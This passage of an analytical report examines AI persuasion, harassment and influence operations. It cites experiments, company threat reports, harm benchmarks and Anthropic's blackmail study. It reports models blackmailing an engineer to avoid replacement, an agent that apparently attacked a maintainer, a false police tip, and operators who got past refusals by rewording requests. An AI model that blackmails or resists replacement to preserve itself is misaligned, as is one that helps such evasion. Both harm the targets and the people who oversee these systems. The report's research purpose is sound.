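Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Techniques that produced more of them were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval is wide (0.05 to 0.99) because the researchers compared only eight techniques. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to focus on facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

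A larger share of those claims were also wrong. A model with web access rated their accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across all the experiments, it rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

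The researchers also estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

These results do not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of good ones. To test whether false claims help, the researchers told one model to make up information. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Another training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, which suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable.

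These findings suggest that a dossier may be more useful to someone planning a personal attack as a source of facts about the target than as a guide to tailoring the message to its reader. The post about Shambaugh used facts in this way, citing a count of accepted changes and two percentages. However, the experiments covered political issues and not attacks on people, so applying their results here is an extrapolation.

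### Why the two studies differ less than they seem to

The 81% gain and the 5% gain don't conflict, because the first is a tailored model's gain over a human and the second is a tailored model's gain over the same model without the data. The debate study's figure for the second comparison is the corrected 48.7% increase in the odds.

A rough conversion puts the two results on the same scale. If the final ratings of people who started with the same opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a gain of 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations. Multiplying this by 1.81, the standard deviation of the logistic distribution behind this kind of odds model, and taking the exponential gives an increase in the odds of about 4%. This lies within the smaller debate study's interval of −2.9% to +127.6%, so the two results are compatible.

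The best estimates still differ about tenfold, since a 48.7% increase in the odds would correspond to more than four points. Chance could explain this, because small experiments often produce estimates far from the truth. Differences in design could also explain some of the gap. British participants defended their own opinions, so even a model without personal data could learn what they thought and adapt its replies. The American debaters argued for a side chosen at random, which revealed much less about them. GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right point may have mattered more than for a model that could list 25 facts.

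One study casts doubt on the idea that conversation hides the benefit of tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 write single messages to people who could not reply. Some participants read a message based on their personal traits and beliefs, and others read a generic one. The study covered immigration, with 1,862 participants, and the role of teachers' political views in schools, with 1,819. The persuasive approaches they tested generally moved people by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points, but a difference of 0.43 points could easily have gone undetected.

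### The secret experiment on Reddit

Participants in all these studies knew they were taking part in research. A team at the University of Zurich wanted to test people who did not know, and chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The software assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.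 The software generated 16 drafts for each post, and another model chose one by comparing them in pairs. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content.

The accounts also used various invented identities. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that one account, for example, claimed to be a rape victim and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

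Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, replies from the specially trained model 9.0% and human replies 2.7%. The personalised replies placed in the 99th percentile of the forum's regular commenters, so hasty or careless human comments do not fully explain their advantage.

The gain from personal data was only 1.2 percentage points. If the posts in the analysis were divided evenly among the three groups, each group had about 159, and the interval for that difference runs from about 7 points worse to 10 points better. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether tailoring helped.

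The comparison with humans is also hard to interpret, because the researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of machine reply but not to human commenters. The software skipped posts that required recent knowledge and picked the best of 16 drafts, whereas most people write one. False testimony may also have helped the machine replies, since someone who claims to have lived through an assault has an authority that an honest commenter without that experience can't match.

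The researchers also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because the posters later deleted them. This could distort the results if, for example, people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post.

The forum's users had not consented to the experiment. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the moderators alerted users after the researchers told the moderators about the experiment, and that Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical". Reddit also threatened to sue. The Decoder reports that the moderators argued the researchers had switched to personalised replies without a new ethics review. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but said the importance of the subject justified it. They described the personal data as broad demographic attributes, but The Decoder found that this did not fully match their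 registered plan. They abandoned the study after the backlash.

Secrecy made the setting realistic, but it meant the researchers could not ask posters whether the guessed traits were correct. They therefore could not distinguish inaccurate tailoring from tailoring that is accurate but ineffective. They also could not record people's opinions before and after, or check them again a month later. A delta shows that someone publicly credited a reply with changing their view, on a forum where people go to have their views challenged.

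### Evidence from 2026

Trials published in 2026 have not clearly shown whether tailored messages persuade better than untailored ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), American participants read a short appeal for each of six cancer charities, then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The researchers sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Some appeals matched the reader's group, some were generic, and some matched a different group, such as an appeal aimed at young, left-leaning atheists shown to an older religious conservative.

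GPT-4.5's appeals raised slightly more money than human ones in both experiments. In the first, with 658 participants, matching the appeal to the reader brought no gain, but a mismatch made it less effective. In the second, with 642 participants, matching helped and a mismatch did no harm. A message written from a dossier may therefore do worse than one that uses no personal data if the dossier describes the wrong person's traits.

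*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026) reports a test outside the laboratory, in which three models wrote adverts for women, men, younger adults and older adults that ran on Meta's platforms. The tailored adverts did not attract significantly more engagement than the untailored ones. However, these groups are very broad, so the adverts were barely personalised.

Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than demographics, but the results depend on the topic. In three studies of personality-tailored messages, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026, *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*) found that stereotypes attached to a topic affected how well a message worked, whatever the reader's personality. For instance, an advert for a climbing holiday that appeals to adventurousness might work even on cautious readers, and an experimenter could wrongly attribute its success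 to tailoring.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a more favourable result. As its title indicates, replies meant to counter abusive posts can be more persuasive when adapted to their context. However, adapting a reply to the conversation differs from adapting it to the reader's traits.

Researchers have not yet combined such trials into a reliable average. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Only one of its 12 comparisons, from the debate study, involved personalisation. Personalisation has been studied for longer in advertising. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) reviewed 53 experiments and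 found that personalised adverts generally worked better than generic ones. But those experiments were not specifically about language models, and recommending a product someone already wants is easier than changing their politics.

For opinions on political issues, the best single estimate is still the British one of 0.43 points out of 100, and the true gain is probably below two points. For purchases and donations, the evidence is too mixed to support one figure. Jacob Teeny, one of the researchers behind the 2024 ChatGPT studies, gives a more favourable view in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion?*, saying that individualised messages generally outperform generic ones. The disagreement arises partly because researchers measure different things. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) separates people's ratings of how persuasive a message is from any change in their attitudes,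 because a reader may recognise and admire a message written for people like them without changing their mind.

A message's persuasiveness may depend more on which model writes it than on the information the model has about the reader. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign adverts, but some were much more persuasive than others, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Estimates of the effect of tailoring based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o may therefore not hold for the models of late 2026, which can gather more information about a reader and may use it better.

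### What the experiments leave untested

Most of these experiments concern immigration, school uniforms and other public issues. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to filter out topics that referred directly to individual people. A reader who has heard arguments about immigration for years may be hard to persuade, but someone who has never heard of Marta has no settled opinion of her, and a single accusation could shape their first impression.

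The nearest evidence concerns famous people. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Unlike Marta's neighbours reading a claim about her, these voters already knew a great deal about the people being discussed and could easily look up what they were told.

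Researchers could study tailored accusations safely by using an invented person. They might show participants a profile of a fictional committee chair, followed by an accusation that is either generic or tailored to what each participant cares about. They would then ask whether the participant still trusts her. The earlier experiments on attacks against scientists tested accusations this way but did not tailor them to the reader.

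The personal data in most of these studies was also much less intimate than the contents of a dossier. Knowing a person's age and political affiliation is little help in predicting what would move them, whereas knowing about an affair or a missing father might help a lot. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain background information might have more effect than the traits they used. Agents can now obtain such information for about $100, so the small gains from demographic data should not reassure people with secrets.

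Another gap in the research is the effect of repeated contact. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude store memories about their users and use them when answering. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may have given it much of what a dossier would contain. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) studied messages encouraging physical activity and found that matching them to people's personalities made no difference to how they rated individual messages. However, people who had received more of the matched messages differed in their overall impressions, an effect that an experiment with a single message would miss.

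Threats need a different kind of test, because a blackmailer wants the target to pay, whatever the target believes. Researchers cannot ethically threaten volunteers with the volunteers' real secrets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind project with 10,101 participants, separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from whether people change their beliefs or behaviour as a result. A study of threats would need to do the same, because a model might write a frightening message that its recipient ignores, or a clumsy one that works because the secret in it is true.

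Averages are also a poor guide to this kind of harm. A mean gain of 0.43 points could come from moving everyone by 0.43 points, or from moving one person in a hundred by 43 points and nobody else. The difference hardly matters to a campaign trying to shift a whole electorate, but a blackmailer who writes to a thousand people could profit from the ten who are badly shaken.

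## A Chinese state harassment operation and what automation would change

Harassing critics around the world used to require a large staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) devotes a chapter to a single ChatGPT account that provides one of the most detailed descriptions of such a staff at work. OpenAI banned the account and links its user to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. The campaign posts that OpenAI later found online did not appear to come from its models.

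### Staff, fake accounts and forgeries

According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI infers that at least hundreds of people did this work across China, using thousands of fake accounts. The user claimed that the operators were active on more than 300 foreign platforms and had made tens of thousands of posts there and millions on Chinese networks.

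The user mentioned over 100 tactics. In one case, operators pretended that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and mass-posted an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. In another, they abused the critic Hui Bo on X until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also created dozens of copies of his account so that people searching for him would find a fake.

Operators also posed as US immigration officers and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. The user quoted a Chinese security official who said operators had forged US county court documents and presented them to a social media platform, hoping it would take content down. The operators did not complete this attempt, but the official thought it had potential.

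Some of the work was physical. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were genuine. The user also described how police might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. An agent could write and email such an accusation, but the employer or landlord would take it less seriously than a visit from the police.

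Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator quoted in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, called the effort "industrialized". That fairly describes the labour involved, but the results were much more uneven.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister later that month. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right leanings.

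ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report, which described a campaign that followed most of the same plan. The refusal had therefore delayed the operators by about two weeks at most.

According to Axios, OpenAI thinks the operators probably used Chinese models running on their own machines. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* also says they likely used another model. But OpenAI's published evidence shows only that they managed without ChatGPT. The user had sketched six lines of attack before asking for help, and a large team could have developed them without any model.

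The campaign attracted almost no attention. OpenAI found its hashtag and memes on several sites, where the most popular image had 108 views and no YouTube video had more than four views. By the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of it.

### What OpenAI observed and what it inferred

OpenAI could read what the user typed, but most of what the user described happened elsewhere, so its investigators searched the public internet for matching activity.

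| What the user described | What OpenAI found elsewhere | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A false obituary for Jie Lijian | An X account that posted an obituary in August 2023, the month the rumour spread | Who ran the account |
| Mass complaints about Hui Bo | X had restricted his account, and copies of it appeared in searches | Whether complaints caused the restriction |
| A website with personal information about more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same unusual name, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024 | What effect it had on the dissidents |
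| A campaign against Takaichi | Matching hashtags and memes, many from accounts created in late October 2025 | Who or what wrote the plan |
| Forged court papers and fake immigration officers | No public trace | Whether either event took place |

The website's name, "pro-Japan exhibition hall", is good evidence of a connection because two unconnected people would be unlikely to choose it. One X account is also evidence of a link between two of the campaigns. It posted nine replies in January attacking the dissident Li Ying and a human rights group, then used the anti-Takaichi hashtag in November.

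People who write progress reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 also used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and its operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Chinese user's less flattering figures are easier to believe. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

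The user also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify this but takes it seriously because of the physical and psychological harassment the user described. Only OpenAI can inspect the account, so outsiders have to trust what it says about the user's identity and messages. OpenAI also has an interest in publicising a refusal by its own model.

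### Li Ying and the later reports

Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, appears again in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). This time the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for short comments insulting him. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT supplied the information.

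The same users did get help with other parts of their work. ChatGPT wrote comments and made images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, edited work reports, and extracted usernames and formatted them for spreadsheets. These are ordinary tasks, and a list of usernames alone gives little sign of harassment.

ChatGPT was less consistent with a second group of accounts. Their users had it write large batches of short comments on many topics, some meant to harass Chinese dissidents. OpenAI does not explain why the model wrote these comments but refused to insult Li. The reason may be that a request naming one person is easier to recognise as an attack than a bulk request covering many topics. The second group also asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. It gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. Most of the posts OpenAI found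 had little or no engagement.

Later reports describe more attacks on individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. In one, an Istanbul technology company built a platform to manipulate Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake accounts and invented dossiers accusing an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused some requests and identified one document as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform.

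A Russian operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. In another operation, someone cloned a real activist's account to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts in Iran. This is particularly dangerous because the contacts may tell a friend things they would never tell a stranger.

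In August, OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), about accounts that promoted a self-described community of experts. Its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under invented names. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

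### Which work software can take over

The Chinese operation was already partly automated. Its user described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and claimed that teams had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The operation still needed hundreds of people. The table compares their work with what software has done in other cases.

| Stage | What people did in the Chinese operation | What software has done elsewhere | What remains scarce |
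|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Profiled targets, with some help from AI | Compiled long dossiers for about $100 each | Accuracy |
| Writing | Produced posts, complaints and forgeries | Written a personal attack without a human draft | Very little |
| Publishing | Ran thousands of fake accounts | Managed about 1,000 fake accounts | Accounts that people trust |
| Spreading | Posted in bulk and approached influencers | Posted in bulk | Readers |
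| Coordinating | Followed plans and reported to superiors | Worked from shared instruction files | Coordination that leaves no pattern |

Automation has gone furthest in the writing stage. Anthropic traced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages to one Claude account run by a French advertising agency. The agency published them on about 70 invented news sites and promoted them through more than 250 fake commenters. Most of the articles attracted little attention.

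Long private conversations used to be more expensive to automate because someone had to answer each message. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) measured the cost of running romance scams with agents in a simulated online environment. Medium-sized open models cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. Very small models were not capable enough, and the safeguards of the leading commercial models held. No real victims took part, so the study doesn't show how much money these scams would make.

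Actual scammers still relied on people for the hardest part of the work. OpenAI describes a Cambodian operation where a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist to make first contact. Human workers later pressed victims for larger payments, using ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. A harasser could divide the work the same way, leaving routine messages to software and taking over when the target seemed frightened.

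Accounts are harder to produce than text. Software can open an account in seconds, but followers and a believable history take time to build. The Malaysian platform made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before using it. An operator can avoid the wait by impersonating someone who already has a reputation, as with the activist.

How many people see a post can depend more on the account's follower count than on the text. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets in one batch, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

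Influence campaigns that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A personal attack could spread the same way if a journalist repeated it.

But view counts are a poor measure of the harm that threats and private messages can do, because many attacks on individuals need hardly any readers. If Marta the pharmacist receives a forged letter threatening her licence, only she has to believe it, and an accusation sent to her employer needs one reader. OpenAI distinguishes the Chinese operation's public posts, which visibly had little impact, from its direct approaches to targets, which the user claimed were much more effective.

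Coordinating hundreds of people takes a lot of work, and the user's progress reports were part of it. Shared files can replace some of that work. Anthropic found operators who stored their instructions, approved sources and banned words in files that they reused across hundreds of sessions. People producing content this way didn't need to know one another.

Central control also makes an operation easier to expose. Several of the French agency's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, and investigators used shared hosting to trace all 70 or so sites to one operator. A careful operator could vary the timing and pay for separate hosting, but would lose some of the savings from automation.

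### The cost of a thousand dossiers

Figures from the dossier study by Paleka and colleagues give a rough estimate of the cost of research on this scale. At $100 each, 1,000 dossiers would cost $100,000. The volunteers estimated that each dossier represented 30 hours of human work, so 1,000 would take 30,000 hours. At the $72 an hour that the study paid its investigators, that work would cost $2.16 million, and one investigator working 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years to finish it.

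This assumes that other targets are as easy to research as the volunteers and that the agent never refuses or loses access to a site. It also relies on the volunteers' guess of 30 hours. If the true figure were ten, the human cost would fall to $720,000, still about seven times the agent's.

If strangers' dossiers contained errors as often as the volunteers' did, just under 970 of the 1,000 would contain at least one. Some errors, such as a wrong date, may not matter much, so it is more useful to count the dossiers that contain a seriously harmful falsehood. If 3% of claims are false and, as 爱范儿 reports, 13% of those are potentially very harmful, there would be one such falsehood in every 256 claims.

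If each of the 1,000 dossiers contains 115 claims and the errors are independent, about 360 dossiers would contain a potentially very harmful falsehood. With 400 claims each, about 790 would. In practice, errors probably cluster, for example when an agent confuses two people, so fewer people would be affected but there would be more false claims about each of them.

Checking the dossiers would use up much of the time saved. Each is 12,800 words long, so one person reading 240 words a minute would need about 890 hours, or 22 weeks of full-time work, just to read them all. An attacker could have another model pick out the damaging passages, but that model could not independently check which ones were false.

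An attacker looking for a way to approach a target may not need a dossier this long. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) reports a system that profiled 14 participants from social media in an average of 508 seconds each, for 14 to 18 cents per profile in model fees. At that rate, profiling 1,000 people one after another would take about six days and cost at most $180. These profiles are much less thorough than the $100 dossiers, so an attacker could start with them and pay for full dossiers only on the most promising targets.

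These estimates cover only research. An attacker who finds a secret about Marta may still lack an account that her neighbours trust, and hiring a hundred agents does not provide an audience for each one.

### The forecast of malicious AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect software to overcome some of these limits. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026), they define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories that work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. The agents would vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions and operate across several platforms. The researchers warn that swarms could create a false impression of public agreement and carry out mass harassment.

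Their article is a forecast, and the operations exposed since only partly support it. The Malaysian platform combined many of these elements, including about 1,000 persistent accounts and software to direct them. However, Anthropic found no evidence that the platform's content had spread into genuine communities. The operator's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, but one of the platform's functions was to produce artificial views.

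One objection to the forecast is that it focuses on producing and coordinating messages, when the main difficulty is getting people to pay attention. The Rybar tweets support this objection, as does Moltbook, the site for agents, where almost no comments received upvotes.

Defenders of the forecast can reply that investigators mostly find the operations that make mistakes. A swarm that varied its timing and wording well enough would not appear in any company's report. In the secret Reddit experiment, machine-written replies persuaded members of a real community for months without being noticed, although researchers checked each reply before posting it. It is too early to dismiss the forecast, but a lack of evidence should not count in its favour either.

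Swarms may be more dangerous to a single person than to a national election. Changing an election result requires persuading many people, whereas 20 believable accounts on a town forum could convince Marta that her neighbours despise her. The accounts would not have to persuade any of her actual neighbours. According to the user, the Chinese operation similarly directed more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments about a pro-Taiwan X account. An agent could run that many accounts for one harasser if the platform failed to notice.

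### When other software repeats the attack

An attack that no person reads can still do harm if software acts on it. Some of the Chinese operation's tactics were aimed at software from the start. Operators filed complaints to trigger X's automated enforcement, and the copies of Hui Bo's account appeared in X's search results.

Chatbots with web access give harassers another opportunity. When someone asks about a person, the chatbot searches the web and summarises some of the results. A single hostile post makes little difference to a celebrity, who has thousands of pages written about them. There may be only five about Marta, and if one accuses her of taking bribes, the accusation will probably appear in the summary. The summary may also leave out signs that the page is unreliable, such as a furious tone or an anonymous author.

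Hiring software could repeat the accusation without Marta ever knowing. If 40 employers used the same screening service and it marked her down because of the post, she could lose 40 chances of a job without anyone having read the attack. Shambaugh had a similar worry about how a future employer's chatbot would interpret the post about him. A reply on Marta's website would help only if the software found it and gave it enough weight.

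Audits of chatbots have tested part of this process with false news stories, and their results differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. About a third of the answers repeated the claims. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) audited four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that chatbots cited these sites mainly when more reliable sources were scarce.

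The second audit is more reassuring about famous topics than about private people like Marta, because reliable sources about her are always scarce. No newspaper has reason to investigate whether she took a bribe. Still, both audits dealt with political news, and chatbots may treat accusations against private individuals more cautiously.

Researchers could directly test how personal attacks affect automated hiring by using invented applicants and a closed collection of web pages. They would give a screening system the same application several times, adding a personal attack to the search results in some runs and both the attack and a reply in others. If the score fell when they added the attack, the system had used it. The runs with a reply would show whether an applicant could repair the damage. Researchers could also vary whether the attack came from an unknown blog or an apparently respectable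 news site, since operators have created many of the latter.

Software can also introduce mistakes when it summarises an accurate page. Ars Technica, for example, published false quotations that came from a chatbot's paraphrase of Shambaugh's post. Once another site copies the mistake, a later search may find two pages that appear to confirm each other.

### How often agents harass people

Nobody knows how common agent harassment is. Nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples. Without a collection, nobody can tell whether such harassment is becoming more common.

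The companies' reports can't fill this gap. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. That count includes propaganda campaigns with no individual target and omits private harassers whom investigators never noticed. Anthropic says it selects its most notable and novel cases, so the share involving harassment doesn't show how common harassment is among all misuse. Neither company can see what people do with open models on their own computers.

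Many victims also have good reasons to stay silent. Someone blackmailed by an agent over a real affair is unlikely to post the message online. Others may never learn that software wrote the messages they received. Public attacks on open-source maintainers may be overrepresented among known cases because the dispute and the agent's account are often visible.

Agents can cause related harm even when no one intends harassment. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, and that Anthropic detected and reported it two months later. A false tip could lead police to question an innocent person. A collection limited to hostile blog posts would miss incidents like this.

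A useful collection would record the strength of the evidence that an agent acted, the instructions its operator gave it, and what happened to the target. It would also need to avoid republishing the accusations, since a searchable archive would spread them further. Even a complete archive of reported cases would not show how common such attacks are. To estimate that, researchers could survey a random sample of a group that regularly deals with agents, such as open-source maintainers, and ask how many had rejected an agent's work in the past year and how many of those rejections had led to a personal attack.

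## Tests of whether models refuse to attack or threaten people

Researchers can test in the laboratory whether models attack people before anyone gets hurt, whereas a survey of maintainers would count attacks after they happened. They can test whether a model refuses when a person asks it for a personal attack, as when the baker orders a post against Marta the pharmacist. They can also test whether an agent holds back when nobody has asked for an attack but one would help with its task, as when the baker's only instruction is to get him a market stall.

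Tests showing that an agent refuses harmful requests are weak evidence that it won't attack or threaten someone unprompted, because in that case there is no harmful request to refuse.

### What models write when refusal fails

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 80,539 harmful texts from 23 models to compare what models produce when their safeguards fail. Of these, 3,994 fall under harassment and defamation, a category that also includes impersonating a real person to deceive. Another 3,907 concern privacy, including help with locating or stalking someone.

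The researchers ran each model as an agent on what looked like ordinary technical work. The instructions contained no examples of abuse, yet every model produced harmful text in all 15 of the study's categories.

The study measures how bad the failures are, but not how often a model refuses. The software discarded output that failed its checks and tried again with a fresh agent, so a model that frequently declined could still contribute many texts.

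Each model's score is the average of two measures. An automated grader rated the harmfulness of each text from 0 to 1, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compared pairs of texts from different models and picked the more harmful one. The second measure is relative, so it would not change if every model's output became milder by the same amount. The two measures correlated only moderately (0.41). Overall scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.70.

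Ma and colleagues conclude that harmfulness grows with a model's general ability, but their evidence for this is weak. The correlation was 0.35, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.149). They have better evidence that more capable models cover a wider range of harmful topics (correlation 0.55, p = 0.018). The sample includes many small or cheap models and none of Anthropic's, and its newest model dates from May 2026, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

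The models differed most clearly in the style of harassment they produced. In the examples that Ma and colleagues describe, DeepSeek's model wrote step-by-step instructions, Grok used hostile symbols and sexualised insults, and Kimi made up realistic personal details to build a coercive story. Kimi's approach is probably the most dangerous for a target, because readers may believe plausible invented details, whereas websites can filter out slurs and readers discount them.

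### Refusal rates and false claims about private people

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open models from Swiss public institutions, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 70 billion. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report results on HarmBench, a general collection of harmful requests. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of plain requests but 31.5% of human-written jailbreaks. Across both kinds, it complied with 26.5%, compared with 1.6% for a Qwen model of similar size and 39.2% for the much larger Llama 3.3. Harassment requests are at most a part of HarmBench, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the models would respond to a request for a personal attack.

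The Apertus team also tested for defamation of private people, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. In one test, they asked about a lawsuit that never happened, to see whether the model would answer as if it were real. In the other, they checked whether the model would mix true details that identify a private person with false claims about that person's life.

The team gives no percentages. The models nearly always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, which the team chose because it has relatively little training text. In the second test, results varied a lot between languages and names. The models refused most attempts, and their other answers carried disclaimers or were too vague to identify a real person.

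These tests measure whether a model gives false information to a user who wants facts, rather than whether it helps a user who wants to hurt somebody. They are still relevant to personal attacks, because an agent that compiles a dossier on Marta can include a false accusation in the same way. The team's results were less reassuring on short factual questions about real subjects, where the smaller model gave a false answer 71.5% of the time and the larger one 59.6%. A model that is cautious when a question mentions a lawsuit may still give a false answer about where someone studied.

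### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for when an agent independently chooses a harmful action to reach a goal. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model worked for a fictional company and had access to its email. The emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model's only real options were to accept its replacement or to use the affair to prevent it.

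Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan calls 79% the lowest rate, but VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives a range of 65% to 96% for the major companies' models, so at least one had a lower rate.

The models' reasoning showed at least a surface understanding of what they were doing. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, reproduces typical reasoning from such a run. The model identified the affair as its most effective leverage, acknowledged that using it could count as blackmail, and put its assigned goal first.

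The scenario was contrived, as Anthropic's researchers conceded. They deliberately forced a choice between failure and harm, and noted that real work usually offers other options. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". An experiment designed to make a risk vivid is a bad way to estimate how common it is. The 96% figure describes what Opus 4 did when it had a secret to use and no other way to keep its place. It does not measure how often agents end up in that position. But the result, even from a contrived scenario, does show that safety training had failed to rule out blackmail.

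The matplotlib agent had far more freedom, since nobody was threatening to replace it and it could have moved on to another project. If it did act on its own, then an agent can attack someone even when it is not under threat and has other options. But it published an accusation rather than making a threat, so the blackmail rates can't be used to estimate how often agents will do what it did.

### Training that reduced the behaviour

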